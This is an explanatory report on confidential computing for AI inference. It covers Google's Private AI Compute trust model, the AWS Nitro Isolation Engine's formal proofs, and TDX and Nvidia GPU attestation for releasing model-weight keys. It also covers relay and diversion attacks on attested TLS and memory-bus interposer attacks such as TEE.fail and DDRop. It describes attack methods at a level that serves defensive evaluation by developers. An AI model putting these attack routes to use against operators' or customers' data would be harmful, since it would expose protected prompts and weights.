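| Private AI Compute, 2025: Anderson and colleagues | 100 person-days, ten consultants | Documents, source code, configuration and demonstrations by Google | 3 medium-risk, 4 low-risk and 4 informational issues | AMD-based confidential computing platform, phone apps |

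The four Google reviews add up to 212 person-days, or roughly one consultant's working year. Reviews of code and running machines have tended to find more issues, although the 2022 review of Confidential Space is an exception. A ten-day review of documents that finds no issues is therefore not a better result than a hundred-day review of code that finds eleven. Providers also decide which reviews to commission and whether to publish them, so the public ones probably give a somewhat favourable picture.

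### Why Google as a whole can still read the data

Anderson and colleagues are unusually explicit about whom Google's design keeps out. Much of the design depends on Borg Prime, which coordinates all tasks on Google's network and, in Private AI Compute, also issues the authorization tokens that the other parts rely on.

1. The user's device encrypts a request with a public key that comes with its software. Keystore, a Google service that guards keys, holds the matching private key.
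2. A frontend server inside a trusted execution environment receives the request. It cannot decrypt the request alone and has to ask Keystore.
3. Keystore helps only if the server presents a token signed by Borg Prime.
4. Borg Prime signs the token only after checking an attestation that the server is a genuine trusted execution environment running the expected software.
5. The frontend passes the request to other servers, which identify themselves to each other with further Borg Prime tokens. The request eventually reaches Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, which compute the answer.

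An administrator who controls the hypervisor on any number of these intermediate servers still cannot read users' prompts in the trusted execution environments, because the processors shield that memory from the hypervisor. If the administrator installs an altered frontend that leaks prompts, the frontend's measurement changes, so Borg Prime refuses the token and Keystore decrypts nothing. To read the prompts, the administrator would have to subvert Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware, all of which Google manages under procedures intended to stop any one person from doing so.

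Google as a company can get around all this by making Borg Prime issue a fraudulent token to an altered frontend that sends a copy of each prompt somewhere else. Keystore would accept the token. The user's device would probably not detect this, because in this design it relies on Borg Prime to check the attestation. Cloudflare and Fastly, two outside network companies, would still relay the requests, so Google would not see the address each one came from. Google could read prompts but would have difficulty picking out those of a particular person.

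According to Anderson and colleagues, Google logically must have this power. A chip that runs a model has to work on the actual data, so whoever designs and builds it could add a hidden channel that sends the data out. Homomorphic encryption would prevent this in theory but is far too slow. Google could also split each computation among several companies so that none of them could see the data unless enough of them colluded. That works for simple tasks such as making a digital signature, but Anderson and colleagues estimate that AI inference takes millions to billions of times more computation than such tasks. Users therefore have to trust Google, which makes the TPUs.

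The argument is convincing about chips, but it does not show that Google needs the easier route through Borg Prime. Adding a hidden channel to a chip means designing and manufacturing a new one, and does not affect chips already installed, whereas Google could issue fraudulent tokens for a single day, for instance under a court order, and then stop. Anderson and colleagues reply that central authorization fits a system in which users have to trust Google anyway, and that it uses Google's existing security procedures. They know of no commercially reasonable protection that Google failed to adopt.

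Google could make misuse of Borg Prime easier to detect by letting outsiders check the attestations. It already publishes digests of its server software in a ledger, and says it plans to let experts inspect the attestation evidence too. At the time of the review, only Google and auditors it admitted to its internal systems could verify the components.

The chip maker may also be a different company from the cloud provider. If a developer rents Nvidia GPUs from a cloud provider, Nvidia controls the chip's design and the provider runs the data center, so the provider would need Nvidia's help to leak data through a channel hidden in the chip.

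### How quickly a review goes out of date

A SOC 2 report is months old when customers get it, but another one follows. Redford and Kuan described their Nitro review for NCC as an assessment at one point in time, yet AWS was still using the report in December 2026, when it was more than three and a half years old. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi's post announcing new isolation software for 2026, cites NCC as having independently validated AWS's approach.

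Since NCC's review, AWS (2024) has published a new edition of the Nitro design paper, an earlier version of which NCC used as a source. On 1 December 2026, Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, reported the launch of a seventh generation of Nitro cards, with four times the bandwidth of the sixth. The new cards do not undermine NCC's findings, because NCC never assessed the old ones. A new administrative API or a change in how AWS approves software might undermine them, and customers would have no obvious way to notice either.

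Confidential Space is the only one of these systems that NCC has publicly reviewed twice. In 2022 NCC spent 68 person-days on the review and found no vulnerabilities. In 2025 it spent half as long and found twelve minor issues, with one of the same consultants on the team. The product had changed in between, so the first team may not have missed anything. But a customer who relied on the 2022 report in 2025 would have misjudged how well Google had hardened the current version.

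A provider could keep its review useful by repeating it after major changes and having the consultants compare the new version of the architecture with the one they saw before. Customers who receive a commissioned review should read the exclusions before the findings, and can ask which version the review covered and what the provider has changed since.

### A machine-checked proof for part of Nitro

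In 2026 AWS released a different kind of evidence about the hypervisor, which NCC had left out of its review. Amazon Science's *EC2's formally verified "isolation engine" provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes how AWS moved the Nitro hypervisor's job of keeping virtual machines apart into a small program called the Nitro Isolation Engine. The rest of the hypervisor still creates and schedules virtual machines, but it can no longer access their contents directly. It has to send requests to the engine, which checks each one before acting.

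Because the engine is small, AWS could apply formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to establish properties of a program. Unlike testing, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers every input and state that the mathematical model allows. The program Isabelle/HOL checked each step of the proofs. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) reported about 260,000 lines of models and proofs in December 2025, and the total had grown to 330,000 by the engine's general release.

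The team first proved that the engine's operations follow their specification. For example, if a virtual processor that is already running requests to be turned on, the engine returns a particular error code and changes nothing else. The proof also shows that operations always finish and never access memory through an invalid address. A separate integrity result shows that operations on one virtual machine do not change the private state of the others.

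For confidentiality, the team proved a form of noninterference. This property requires that if an observer cannot tell two states of the system apart before a step, the observer cannot tell the resulting states apart either.

Suppose two machines are identical except for a secret number, which is 0 in one and 1 in the other. If some step copies the number to a place where the observer can look, the observer can tell the machines apart and the property fails. If no step can ever let the observer tell them apart, the observer cannot learn the number. The theorem makes an exception for information that a virtual machine is allowed to release, so a reader of the proof would want to check what the specification allows.

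This is much stronger evidence of memory isolation than interviews could provide, because the proof concerns the program itself rather than an engineer's description of it. The proof does not yet cover the whole engine. According to a 2026 conference abstract by Chong, Dockins and other members of the team, the covered parts include the core operations for managing virtual machines, power management and some of the handling of memory faults. The team still has to verify the management of PCI devices and of the virtual interrupt controller. PCI matters particularly to AI developers because it is the standard connection between a server and its accelerators.

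Saidi also says the proof assumes correct hardware and a correct compiler for Rust, the language the engine is written in. The proof does not cover storage encryption, the Nitro cards or access to the building.

The engine runs only on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor. The first such instances, M9g and M9gd, are general-purpose, so a developer who serves a large model on Nvidia GPUs should ask AWS whether the host has the engine. Even if it does, the customer needs evidence that the server is running the version AWS verified, but AWS signs its own attestations.

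Customers may not be able to inspect the proof either. InfoQ's *AWS Introduces Fifth-Generation Graviton Processor with M9g Instances* (2026) reported in January that AWS would give customers access to the code and the proofs. When the engine became generally available later that year, Saidi still described third-party access as a plan. AWS has published its general proof tools as AutoCorrode. *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, a tutorial at the programming-languages conference PLDI, offered researchers exercises drawn from the project.

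If AWS releases everything, outsiders can run the checker themselves instead of trusting AWS or a consultant about whether the proof is valid. They would still have to judge whether the specification describes the protection they want. With only the published descriptions and exercises, customers have to trust AWS about what the full proof contains.

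## Remote attestation, step by step

Audits, design reviews and proofs don't show what software a particular server is running when a customer uses it. Remote attestation can show much of this for a server with a trusted execution environment (TEE), because the cloud provider can't forge signatures from Intel and Nvidia chips by itself.

Suppose a developer keeps encrypted model weights in a provider's storage and the decryption key in a key service on its own premises. The developer rents a confidential VM on a server with an Nvidia GPU and an Intel processor, which protects the VM with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). The key service should release the key only to a genuine TEE that runs the developer's software and has a protected GPU. All the evidence that these conditions are met arrives over a network the provider controls.

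### From a random number to a signed quote

The key service generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the VM. It uses a new nonce every time, so a signed report that contains the nonce must have been created after the request.

By then the processor has already recorded what the VM loaded. When the host starts the VM, TDX hashes the VM's initial memory, which mostly holds its virtual firmware. As the VM boots, each stage hashes the next one and adds the hash to a runtime register. Software can't set these registers to a value of its choice. It can only extend them:

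new register value = hash(old register value ‖ hash of the new component)

The symbol ‖ means joining two strings of data. Because each new value depends on the old one, a VM that has loaded a malicious program can't get back to the expected value by loading harmless ones afterwards. The VM also logs what it loads, so a verifier can repeat the calculation from the log and check whether the result matches the signed register value.

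The VM then creates a key pair for its connection to the key service over TLS, the protocol that also encrypts web traffic. It hashes the public key together with the nonce and supplies the result as "report data". The *ENCLAVEX* paper (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), which presents a design for running AI models in TEEs, describes how the report is signed. The VM gets a report from the TDX module, Intel's software for managing protected VMs, and passes it to a quoting enclave, a small protected program on the same host. The enclave signs the report, and the signed version is called a quote.

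Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, explain the fields of a quote. These matter most for releasing a key:

| Field | Contents | What the developer compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | Hash of the VM's initial state, mainly its virtual firmware | Reference value for the approved firmware |
| RTMR0 | Firmware settings and data | Reference value for the approved settings |
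| RTMR1 | Operating-system kernel, initial file system and boot parameters | Value computed from the developer's own image |
| RTMR2 | Programs that run on the operating system | Value computed from the developer's own image |
| RTMR3 | Reserved | Usually nothing |
| Report data | 64 bytes that the VM supplies | Hash of the nonce and the connection's public key |
| TEE TCB SVN | Security version number of the TDX software | The lowest version the developer accepts |
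| TD attributes | Security settings of the VM | Required settings, such as debugging turned off |

The debugging setting is easy to overlook. If someone starts a TDX virtual machine in debug mode, the host can read its memory, even if the quote has a valid signature and every measurement matches.

The VM's software chooses the report data, and TDX signs it without interpreting it. Malicious software can also copy a nonce into the report data, so a customer can rely on that data only if the measurements match the expected values.

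### Certificates and reference values

Anyone can make a file that looks like a quote, so the verifier starts with the signature. The quoting enclave signs with a key certified by a second key, the Provisioning Certification Key, which is specific to that processor and its security version. Intel certifies the second key. The verifier follows this chain of certificates up to Intel and checks that Intel hasn't revoked any of them, as it might after a key leaked.

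A valid chain shows that a genuine Intel processor produced the quote, but not that the software was harmless, because a genuine processor will also measure and sign for malicious software. Old TDX software with a known flaw also produces valid signatures, so the developer needs a minimum security version.

The developer therefore has to know which measurements to expect. It can calculate the hashes for its own image fairly easily by building the image itself, but the virtual firmware usually comes from the cloud provider. Some providers also put a paravisor, a layer of their own software, inside the confidential VM beneath the customer's operating system. Rezabek and colleagues point out that customers need the paravisor's source code so they can build it themselves and compare the result with the quote. Microsoft did not always publish the source of Azure's paravisor, but it has since released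 an open-source paravisor called OpenHCL. Without source code, a developer can confirm that the server runs the version the provider named, but has no good way to find out what that version does. Public lists of approved software can make it harder for a provider to name a different version to each customer.

### The separate GPU report

A TDX quote covers the processor side only. The GPU has its own keys, its own firmware and its own report.

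*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes much of the GPU side of attestation. Nvidia publishes little of the firmware, so the description draws on intercepted traffic between Nvidia's drivers and an H100 GPU. Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into each chip during manufacture, and only a security processor inside the GPU appears to have access to it. The GPU signs its reports with another key, which traces back to that identity.

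Schambach and colleagues describe the check itself:

1. The verifier sends the GPU a nonce.
2. The GPU returns a signed report with the nonce and measurements of its current state.
3. The verifier follows the certificates up to Nvidia and asks an Nvidia online service whether any of them has been revoked.
4. The report identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier downloads Nvidia's reference measurements for those versions and compares them one by one.

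If everything matches, the verifier has good evidence that a genuine Nvidia GPU is running known firmware with its confidential mode on. The firmware, unlike the VM's image, comes from Nvidia, so the developer has to take the reference values from Nvidia too.

The developer also needs to know that this is the GPU its VM will use. A GPU report shows that some protected GPU answered the nonce, but an operator could perhaps fetch that report from a GPU in another server. In *ENCLAVEX*, software inside the confidential VM requests the report from the GPU. The VM's driver also negotiates a shared secret with the GPU, which both use to derive the keys for their encrypted link. The developer therefore relies on the VM's driver and checking software to request the report from the same GPU that they then send data to. That is reasonable as long as the TDX measurements cover this software, which they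 do if it is part of the developer's image.

### Releasing the key

The developer's key service now has a quote, a GPU report and an open connection. It releases the key only if all of these hold:

- The quote's signature is valid, and Intel has not revoked the certificates.
- The security version is recent enough, and debugging is off.
- MRTD and the runtime registers match the reference values.
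- The report data equals the hash of this nonce and the public key at the other end of this connection.
- The GPU report has a valid signature, the right nonce and matching measurements, and the GPU is in confidential mode.

The service then sends the key over the connection. The VM decrypts the weights in its protected memory and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted link. If a check fails, the operator still has the encrypted weights but can't decrypt them.

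If an operator swaps the guest image for one that copies the decrypted weights to another server, the new image's different hash changes RTMR1 or RTMR2, and the service refuses. Giving the new image the old name doesn't help, because *ENCLAVEX* and similar systems compare hashes. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), a paper on private use of customized models, makes the same point. Its tests include a modified program that keeps its old identifier and an unmodified image with altered boot parameters. Altered boot parameters matter because they could, for instance, open a console that the developer meant to keep closed.

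An operator might leave the image alone but turn off the GPU's confidential mode. According to Gu and colleagues, this mode is a stored setting that takes effect at the next reset. Their threat model assumes that an attacker can reach the GPU's configuration through ordinary administrative tools or the server's management controller. After changing the setting, the operator could reset the GPU and attach it to the VM. The TDX quote would still pass because nothing it measures has changed. Only the GPU report would show the problem, so a developer who checked the quote alone could send weights to an unprotected GPU.

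If the operator saves a quote while the server is running the right image and presents it after installing another image, the check fails because the quote contains a hash of the old nonce, which the operator can't change without invalidating the signature. Forwarding a fresh quote from another, properly configured VM also fails. The nonce is right, but the public key in the report data belongs to that VM, not to the machine at the end of the connection. If the operator only passes encrypted traffic to the proper VM, no harm results, because the traffic stays encrypted until it is inside the TEE.

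One route to customer data can stay open even when all of these checks pass. Many AI services use Kubernetes, which starts and manages software containers across many machines. Schambach and colleagues warn that a Kubernetes administrator can use a standard command, `kubectl exec`, to open a session inside a confidential VM and read data there. Where the provider manages Kubernetes, that administrator may be one of its operators. The measurements still match because the command is an ordinary feature of software that the developer approved. The *ENCLAVEX* design adds a measured module to the VM's kernel. The module hashes the running application so that the key goes to that application and not to the whole VM. The design also disables memory dumps inside the VM. A developer could also build an image that doesn't accept such commands.

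The checks cover the machine's state when the key is released. *SoK* (2025), a study of whom customers trust when they use confidential VMs in public clouds, describes attestation as a way to verify a workload's initial state. Later attestations can detect changes recorded in the runtime registers, but the VM already has the key by then.

### Who runs the verifier

The developer in this example runs the checks itself, but many customers leave them to somebody else. *TLS and TEEs*, a post by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina about the confidential-computing platform Cocos AI, describes two standard arrangements. In the "background-check" model, the machine sends its evidence to the customer, who checks it or passes it to a verifier. In the "passport" model, the machine sends its evidence to a verifier and forwards only the result to the customer.

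Customers get the strongest evidence by running the verifier themselves. Cocos AI works this way, and its users list acceptable measurements and versions in a policy file. They still need certificates and revocation data from the chipmakers. The main drawback is upkeep, because a routine firmware update changes the measurements, and a key service with outdated reference values will reject a good machine. Developers under time pressure may be tempted to loosen the policy.

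The chipmaker can also run the verifier, as Intel does with Intel Trust Authority. Having Intel check the signature on a TDX quote requires little additional trust in Intel, since it could already certify a false key. But the reference values that Intel's service uses still come from Google, according to NCC's 2025 review of Confidential Space.

Customers must trust an independent verifier's code unless the verifier can itself be attested. In *ENCLAVEX*, the service that checks evidence and hands out keys runs in its own TEE, and the user attests it before uploading a policy. The user checks only this service directly, and the service can then check many VMs.

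The cloud provider's own verifier is often the most convenient choice, but its verdict is weaker evidence than the quote itself. Suppose a court orders the provider to copy a customer's weights. The provider starts an altered image, and the processor produces a quote with the wrong measurements. The provider's verifier signs a statement that the machine passed anyway. The customer's key service confirms that the provider's signature is valid and releases the key. This doesn't require forging Intel's signature or breaking TDX. The key service could have detected the wrong measurements if it had received the quote.

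A verdict from the provider gives some protection against a single dishonest employee, who may not have access to the verifier's signing key, but little against the company itself. The same is true of a provider's key-management service that checks attestations before releasing a key, because the provider is enforcing a rule against itself. Customers who use either should at least ask for the raw quote and GPU report and check them elsewhere. Running their own verifier on an ordinary VM in the same cloud would defeat much of the purpose, since the operators they are worried about might be able to alter it.

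### Attacks on attested TLS

A correct verdict is of little use if the key goes to a different machine from the one the verdict covers. Attested TLS, which combines attestation with TLS, is supposed to prevent that. In 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden published two kinds of attack on it, which they call diversion and relay.

In ordinary TLS, a certificate shows which organization a server belongs to. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines Intel's RA-TLS and a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body. Both send attestation evidence in place of the certificate, so the client can check what software a server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker who controls the network can divert the connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE, and the checks still pass. If someone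 has broken one such TEE anywhere, every client is at risk of being diverted to it.

Diversion is a realistic concern with cloud operators because they route the traffic and may be able to start the customer's image on a server of their choice. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes that organizations vouch for their own machines, argues that diversion is dangerous only if it leads to a machine that someone can attack physically. That seems mostly right, because the TEE on an intact machine would still protect the data. But if the cloud provider does the vouching, it does not protect the customer from the provider.

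In a relay attack, the connection ends at the attacker's machine, which doesn't need a TEE. The attacker gets evidence from a genuine TEE and presents it as its own. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks in a mathematical model of a protocol, to analyse seven ways of tying evidence to a connection. All seven produce the evidence during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which both sides agree on keys, and none prevented relay attacks.

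| Contents of the report data | Used by |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, originally |
| Separate attestation nonce | No listed product |
| "Early exporter", a value computed from the client's opening message | No listed product |
| Server's public key | No listed product |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No listed product |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI up to version 0.8.2, an industry proof of concept, Meta's updated specification |
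| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | A version of the IETF proposal |

The server sends its evidence partway through the handshake, but the client and server derive the key that encrypts their actual data only when the server's part of the handshake is complete. The evidence therefore can't include anything that depends on that key.

But some of the seven methods are weaker than others. If the report data contains only a nonce, an attacker can pass the client's nonce to a genuine TEE, collect the evidence and use it on its own connection without stealing anything. If the report data also contains the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key to complete the handshake, and the TEE is supposed to keep that key secret. *TEE Anchor* therefore treats binding to the server's certificate as a robust defence against relay.

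Miladinovic and colleagues, replying for Cocos AI, accepted the finding but argued that their protocol was secure as long as the private key never left the TEE. This defence has some merit, because an attacker who can read a private key from protected memory can probably also read the weights, and then doesn't need a relay attack.

But private keys can leak without anyone breaking into the TEE. Sardar and colleagues give the example of someone outside the TEE supplying the key when the machine starts. A follow-up document, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), adds weak random numbers as another cause. It cites a fault in some AMD Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random values while signalling success. An attacker might guess a key made from such values without reading any memory. The developer's key service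 in this example uses a nonce and a public key, the same combination as Contrast, so it depends on the VM generating its key internally and from sufficiently random values.

### How the affected projects responded

Sardar's group first reported the relay problem to a vendor in October 2025. Cocos AI published an advisory in March 2026, and the flaw is listed as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The public entry, *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026), covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on Intel and AMD processors and describes an attacker who has extracted the TLS private key.

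The IETF proposal was withdrawn in July, a day after the maintainers of the industry proof of concept archived their code. Edgeless Systems published an advisory later that month. In September a smaller company, Privasys, changed two of its software libraries to perform attestation after the handshake. In their September document, Sardar and colleagues said that both Contrast and Meta's system remained vulnerable. Meta had hired Trail of Bits to audit Private Processing, but according to Miladinovic and colleagues, the audit used no formal methods and didn't find the relay attack.

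The September document is an individual submission, not an IETF position, and it argues its case forcefully. It lists 14 published vulnerability entries, but three describe the same flaw in Cocos AI. It also cites Germany's Federal Office for Information Security as confirming the problem, but the statement it quotes is about digital sovereignty and doesn't mention TLS.

Some of the worst entries involve simpler mistakes than handshake timing. One Cocos AI advisory from August, rated 9.1, describes a verifier that could accept AMD evidence with empty report data. In another flaw, which Edgeless Systems rated between 9 and 10, the policies that Contrast generated did not detect every substituted image. An operator swapping an image is the most basic case that attestation should catch. A customer who runs its own verifier should test it with altered images and missing fields, as well as with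 a machine that ought to pass.

Sardar's group recommends attesting after the handshake. The client and server can then each use a TLS function called an exporter to derive a value from their connection's secrets. The TEE puts a hash of this value into the report data, and the client computes the same hash independently. A relay attacker has separate connections to the client and the TEE, with different secrets, so the hashes don't match even if the attacker has the private key. Oina and Miladinovic report in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that Cocos AI 0.9.0 works this way, with the nonce included in the calculation. Sardar's group also proposes a fix inside the handshake, but it ties the evidence only to the handshake key, not to the key for the data.

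Existing services may not need a rewrite. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, a tool that adds this kind of binding without changing the application or its TLS library. The tests so far ran on a server with a Chinese Hygon processor, not on Intel TDX.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, correctly stresses that the research leaves the hardware and attestation itself intact. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, a confidential-computing company, and recommends its approach, which is to attest each machine first, give a shared secret only to those that pass, and build the connection from that secret. Van Lare says this also stops diversion, because an impostor running identical software could not attest. But in the attack that Sardar and colleagues describe, the other machine runs the software in a TEE,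 so it can attest and would receive the secret. The developer still has to check the machine's identity separately. Handing over the secret also requires a secure channel to the right TEE, which brings back the problem of binding.

### What the protection costs

The throughput loss of about 1–3% that Asad and Grunseid measured for well-configured inference on Nvidia's Blackwell B200 GPUs depends partly on the number of GPUs used. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. Calculations on the chip run at practically full speed, but the system has to encrypt commands to the GPU and traffic between GPUs, which slows communication. Training on eight GPUs loses more because it involves a lot of traffic between them.

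Sending commands to the GPU accounts for most of the large slowdowns. Each command took about 3.5 microseconds to send without protection and 15.7 with it. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, protection lengthened the step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the commands into a single CUDA graph, protection added only about 4% to the step time. On one GPU, protection reduced the performance of standard serving software by 35–39% without bundling, and by less than 1% with bundling and some patches.

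Schambach and colleagues got much worse results on the older H200 GPU. Their model, which had only 8 billion parameters, lost about 63% of its throughput when it handled one request at a time and 35% when it handled 64 at once. Their extra layer of application attestation didn't measurably reduce throughput, so the loss came from the confidential VM and the GPU's protected mode. The two studies differ in hardware, software and model size, and it isn't clear how much each contributed to the gap between their results. A developer should probably measure its own model before assuming a 1–3% loss.

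Confidential mode also reserves about 700 MB of a B200's memory, leaving about 183 GB usable, and disables the usual tools for profiling GPU code. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation and VM start-up take. That delay comes before the model starts serving requests, so it matters mostly to developers who start and stop machines often.

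## What attestation leaves to trust

Even when every check passes, the developer's key service depends on three assumptions: the chipmaker keeps its signing keys secret and uses them honestly, the provider's own code inside the confidential VM is harmless, and no one who would tamper with the server has physical access to it. Research in 2025 and 2026 weakened all three.

### The chipmaker's keys

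A chipmaker could help someone impersonate a TEE by certifying a key that exists outside any chip. The impostor could then sign a valid quote, and the developer's key service would send it the key to the weights. But the impostor would also need control of the network to receive the service's connection. A chipmaker acting alone therefore couldn't do much with a false certificate, though a government with legal power over both the chipmaker and the cloud provider might.

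A developer at Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs, raises this possibility in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post from early 2026. The post gives the example of a national security letter, a US government demand for records that the recipient must keep secret. This is a weak example because these letters cover things like billing records, not the content of files or signing keys. Other kinds of order could require more. The developer also suggests, while acknowledging that this is speculation, that Intel and AMD keep the root key of every chip they ship. Whether they do hardly matters for impersonation, since a chipmaker can certify a new key at any time.

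Key theft is a more immediate worry. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to extract the secret behind the signing key on AMD's Milan server processors. AMD's chips derive each signing key from this secret and the firmware version, so someone who has the secret could probably sign as if the chip ran patched firmware and satisfy a minimum version set in the customer's policy.

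*Attestation Azure, GCP and AWS really implement*, an undated comparison by the confidential-computing vendor enclaive, found that the AMD-based confidential VMs it examined on all three clouds ran on Milan processors. Azure and Google Cloud used signing keys derived from the chip's own secret. AWS used keys derived from a seed that AMD maintains, so the theft may affect AWS differently. The providers may have moved to newer processors since the comparison.

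Software attacks can also break the protection itself. *Mior* (2026), a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP (its counterpart to Intel's TDX), lets a malicious hypervisor read and change a confidential VM's memory or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* lets privileged software on AMD processors recover data from confidential VMs, and AMD has assigned it a vulnerability number, CVE-2026-40671. Intel's TDX has had similar vulnerabilities, and Rezabek and colleagues list several attacks on confidential VMs that start from the hypervisor. An operator could carry out attacks like these without physical access to the server. Chipmakers can fix many such flaws with updates, which the customer's key service then has to require.

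### The provider's code on Google Cloud, Azure and AWS

The hyperscalers differ in what they put inside the protected machine and in who signs the evidence about it. The Ritual post has the most detailed public comparison. It calls for providers to adopt standards that would help projects like Ritual's, and it describes the situation in early 2026, so customers should check the details with their provider.

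**Google Cloud** uses Intel's standard attestation for TDX. Google supplies the virtual firmware, publishes it as a binary and signs its expected measurements. But according to the Ritual developer, Google has not published the source code, and outsiders cannot reproduce the build. They would have to reverse engineer the firmware to find out what it does.

Google's host also gives each VM a set of ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system. These tables can contain small programs that the operating system runs. Researchers showed in an attack called BadAML that such programs can read and change the VM's encrypted memory, and the software company Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on an AMD server. Intel's firmware can measure the tables, but Google published no signed reference values for them. A customer could record the measurement and investigate if it changes,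 but that wouldn't reveal a program that was there from the start.

The quote also doesn't show that the machine belongs to Google. Anyone with a TDX server can download Google's firmware and run it there, and the Ritual developer says the resulting quote looks the same as one from Google's data center. Google had not added an operator endorsement, a signed statement that a particular machine is in its custody. It was reportedly working on a way to tie quotes to its machines, perhaps by mid-2026. Confidential Space customers already get a token signed by Google, but that service runs only containers, so it doesn't suit a developer who needs a whole VM.

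**Azure** puts a paravisor between the hardware and the customer's operating system. On TDX, Intel's signature covers the paravisor's measurement. The customer's operating system appears only in a second set of measurements, which the paravisor keeps in a virtual TPM. A TPM (Trusted Platform Module) is a security chip that records and signs measurements, and a virtual TPM does this in software. Microsoft certifies the virtual TPM's signing key, which shows the customer that the VM runs in Azure.

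Microsoft has released the paravisor's source as OpenHCL. But the Ritual developer says there was no reproducible build and no public record linking the source to the measurements in an attestation quote. A customer could therefore read the code but could not tell whether Azure was running it.

The extra layer also changes the key-release check. On the AMD-based Azure machines that enclaive examined, the customer could not put its own nonce and public key in the hardware report, because the virtual TPM supplies that data. The customer instead has to check that the hardware report covers the virtual TPM's key, and then that this key signed the nonce, and a verifier can make a mistake at either step.

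**AWS** signs Nitro attestations itself, with no signature from an outside chipmaker. Each attestation is a single document with one chain of certificates leading to AWS, so it is easy to check. It shows what software was loaded and that the machine belongs to AWS. The Ritual developer also warns that network traffic to a Nitro enclave has to pass through the customer's ordinary EC2 instance, which slows busy workloads.

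The post describes Nitro as having no memory encryption, although enclaive found that AWS was the only one of the three providers to encrypt all memory on the AMD machines it examined. But encrypting the whole server's memory doesn't stop the hypervisor from reading it, so customers still depend on Nitro's design to prevent that. AWS also rents AMD confidential VMs, whose reports are signed with AMD's keys, but it hides the chip's identifier in those reports, so a customer can't tell which processor produced one.

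| | Google Cloud, TDX | Azure, TDX | AWS Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer of the evidence | Intel | Intel for the paravisor, Microsoft's virtual TPM for the customer's system | AWS |
| What outsiders cannot check | What the firmware does | Whether the running paravisor matches the published source | The hypervisor and hardware that produce the attestation |
| Evidence that the machine is the provider's | None in the quote | Microsoft's certificate | AWS's signature |

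The Ritual developer correctly concludes that customers of all three have to trust the operator, but the three differ in what the operator could change secretly. If Google alters its firmware or Microsoft its paravisor, the measurement in the Intel quote changes, and the developer's key service rejects the machine. AWS could change its hypervisor and keep signing the old measurements. Google and Microsoft would need a back door already in the approved version, or in something nobody measures, such as the ACPI tables.

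### Attacks by someone who can touch the server

Between September 2025 and September 2026, academic groups published four attacks that use a small device fitted between a server's processor and its memory.

| Attack | Disclosed | Cost of equipment | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Extracted an Intel signing key and forged quotes |
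| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV | Extracted data from protected memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Extracted Intel signing keys, forged quotes, took keys from inside an AMD confidential VM |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Low, no figure given | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Forged TDX attestation reports, interfered with protected VMs |

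TDX relies on SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting individual programs, to sign quotes. Underhill (2025) reported in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap. They used a forged quote to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain project, and received the secret that its encryption depends on. According to the Ritual developer, getting a signing key took under 45 minutes with WireTap and about 15 minutes with TEE.fail.

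The Battering RAM attack needs only brief access to the motherboard. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed it with the University of Birmingham, says that data-center maintenance staff are one possible route to that access and that the attack leaves no trace.

TEE.fail matters more to AI developers because it works on newer servers and affects GPU attestation. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted an Intel key from a machine with up-to-date attestation status, which let them sign quotes for software running with no protection. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran AI workloads outside any TEE while passing both the Intel and Nvidia checks. They didn't need to break Nvidia's keys, because a forged quote can hide that the software meant to query the right GPU is missing.

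*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that removes some of the practical obstacles. Earlier devices for DDR5 memory were bulky and required slowing the memory down, which somebody might notice. The new one is compact, runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. The researchers used it to put a TDX virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestation reports. The attacker also needs control of the server, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

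Intel and AMD don't regard memory bus interposition attacks as a flaw to fix. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position for SEV-SNP and adds that AMD plans no mitigations.

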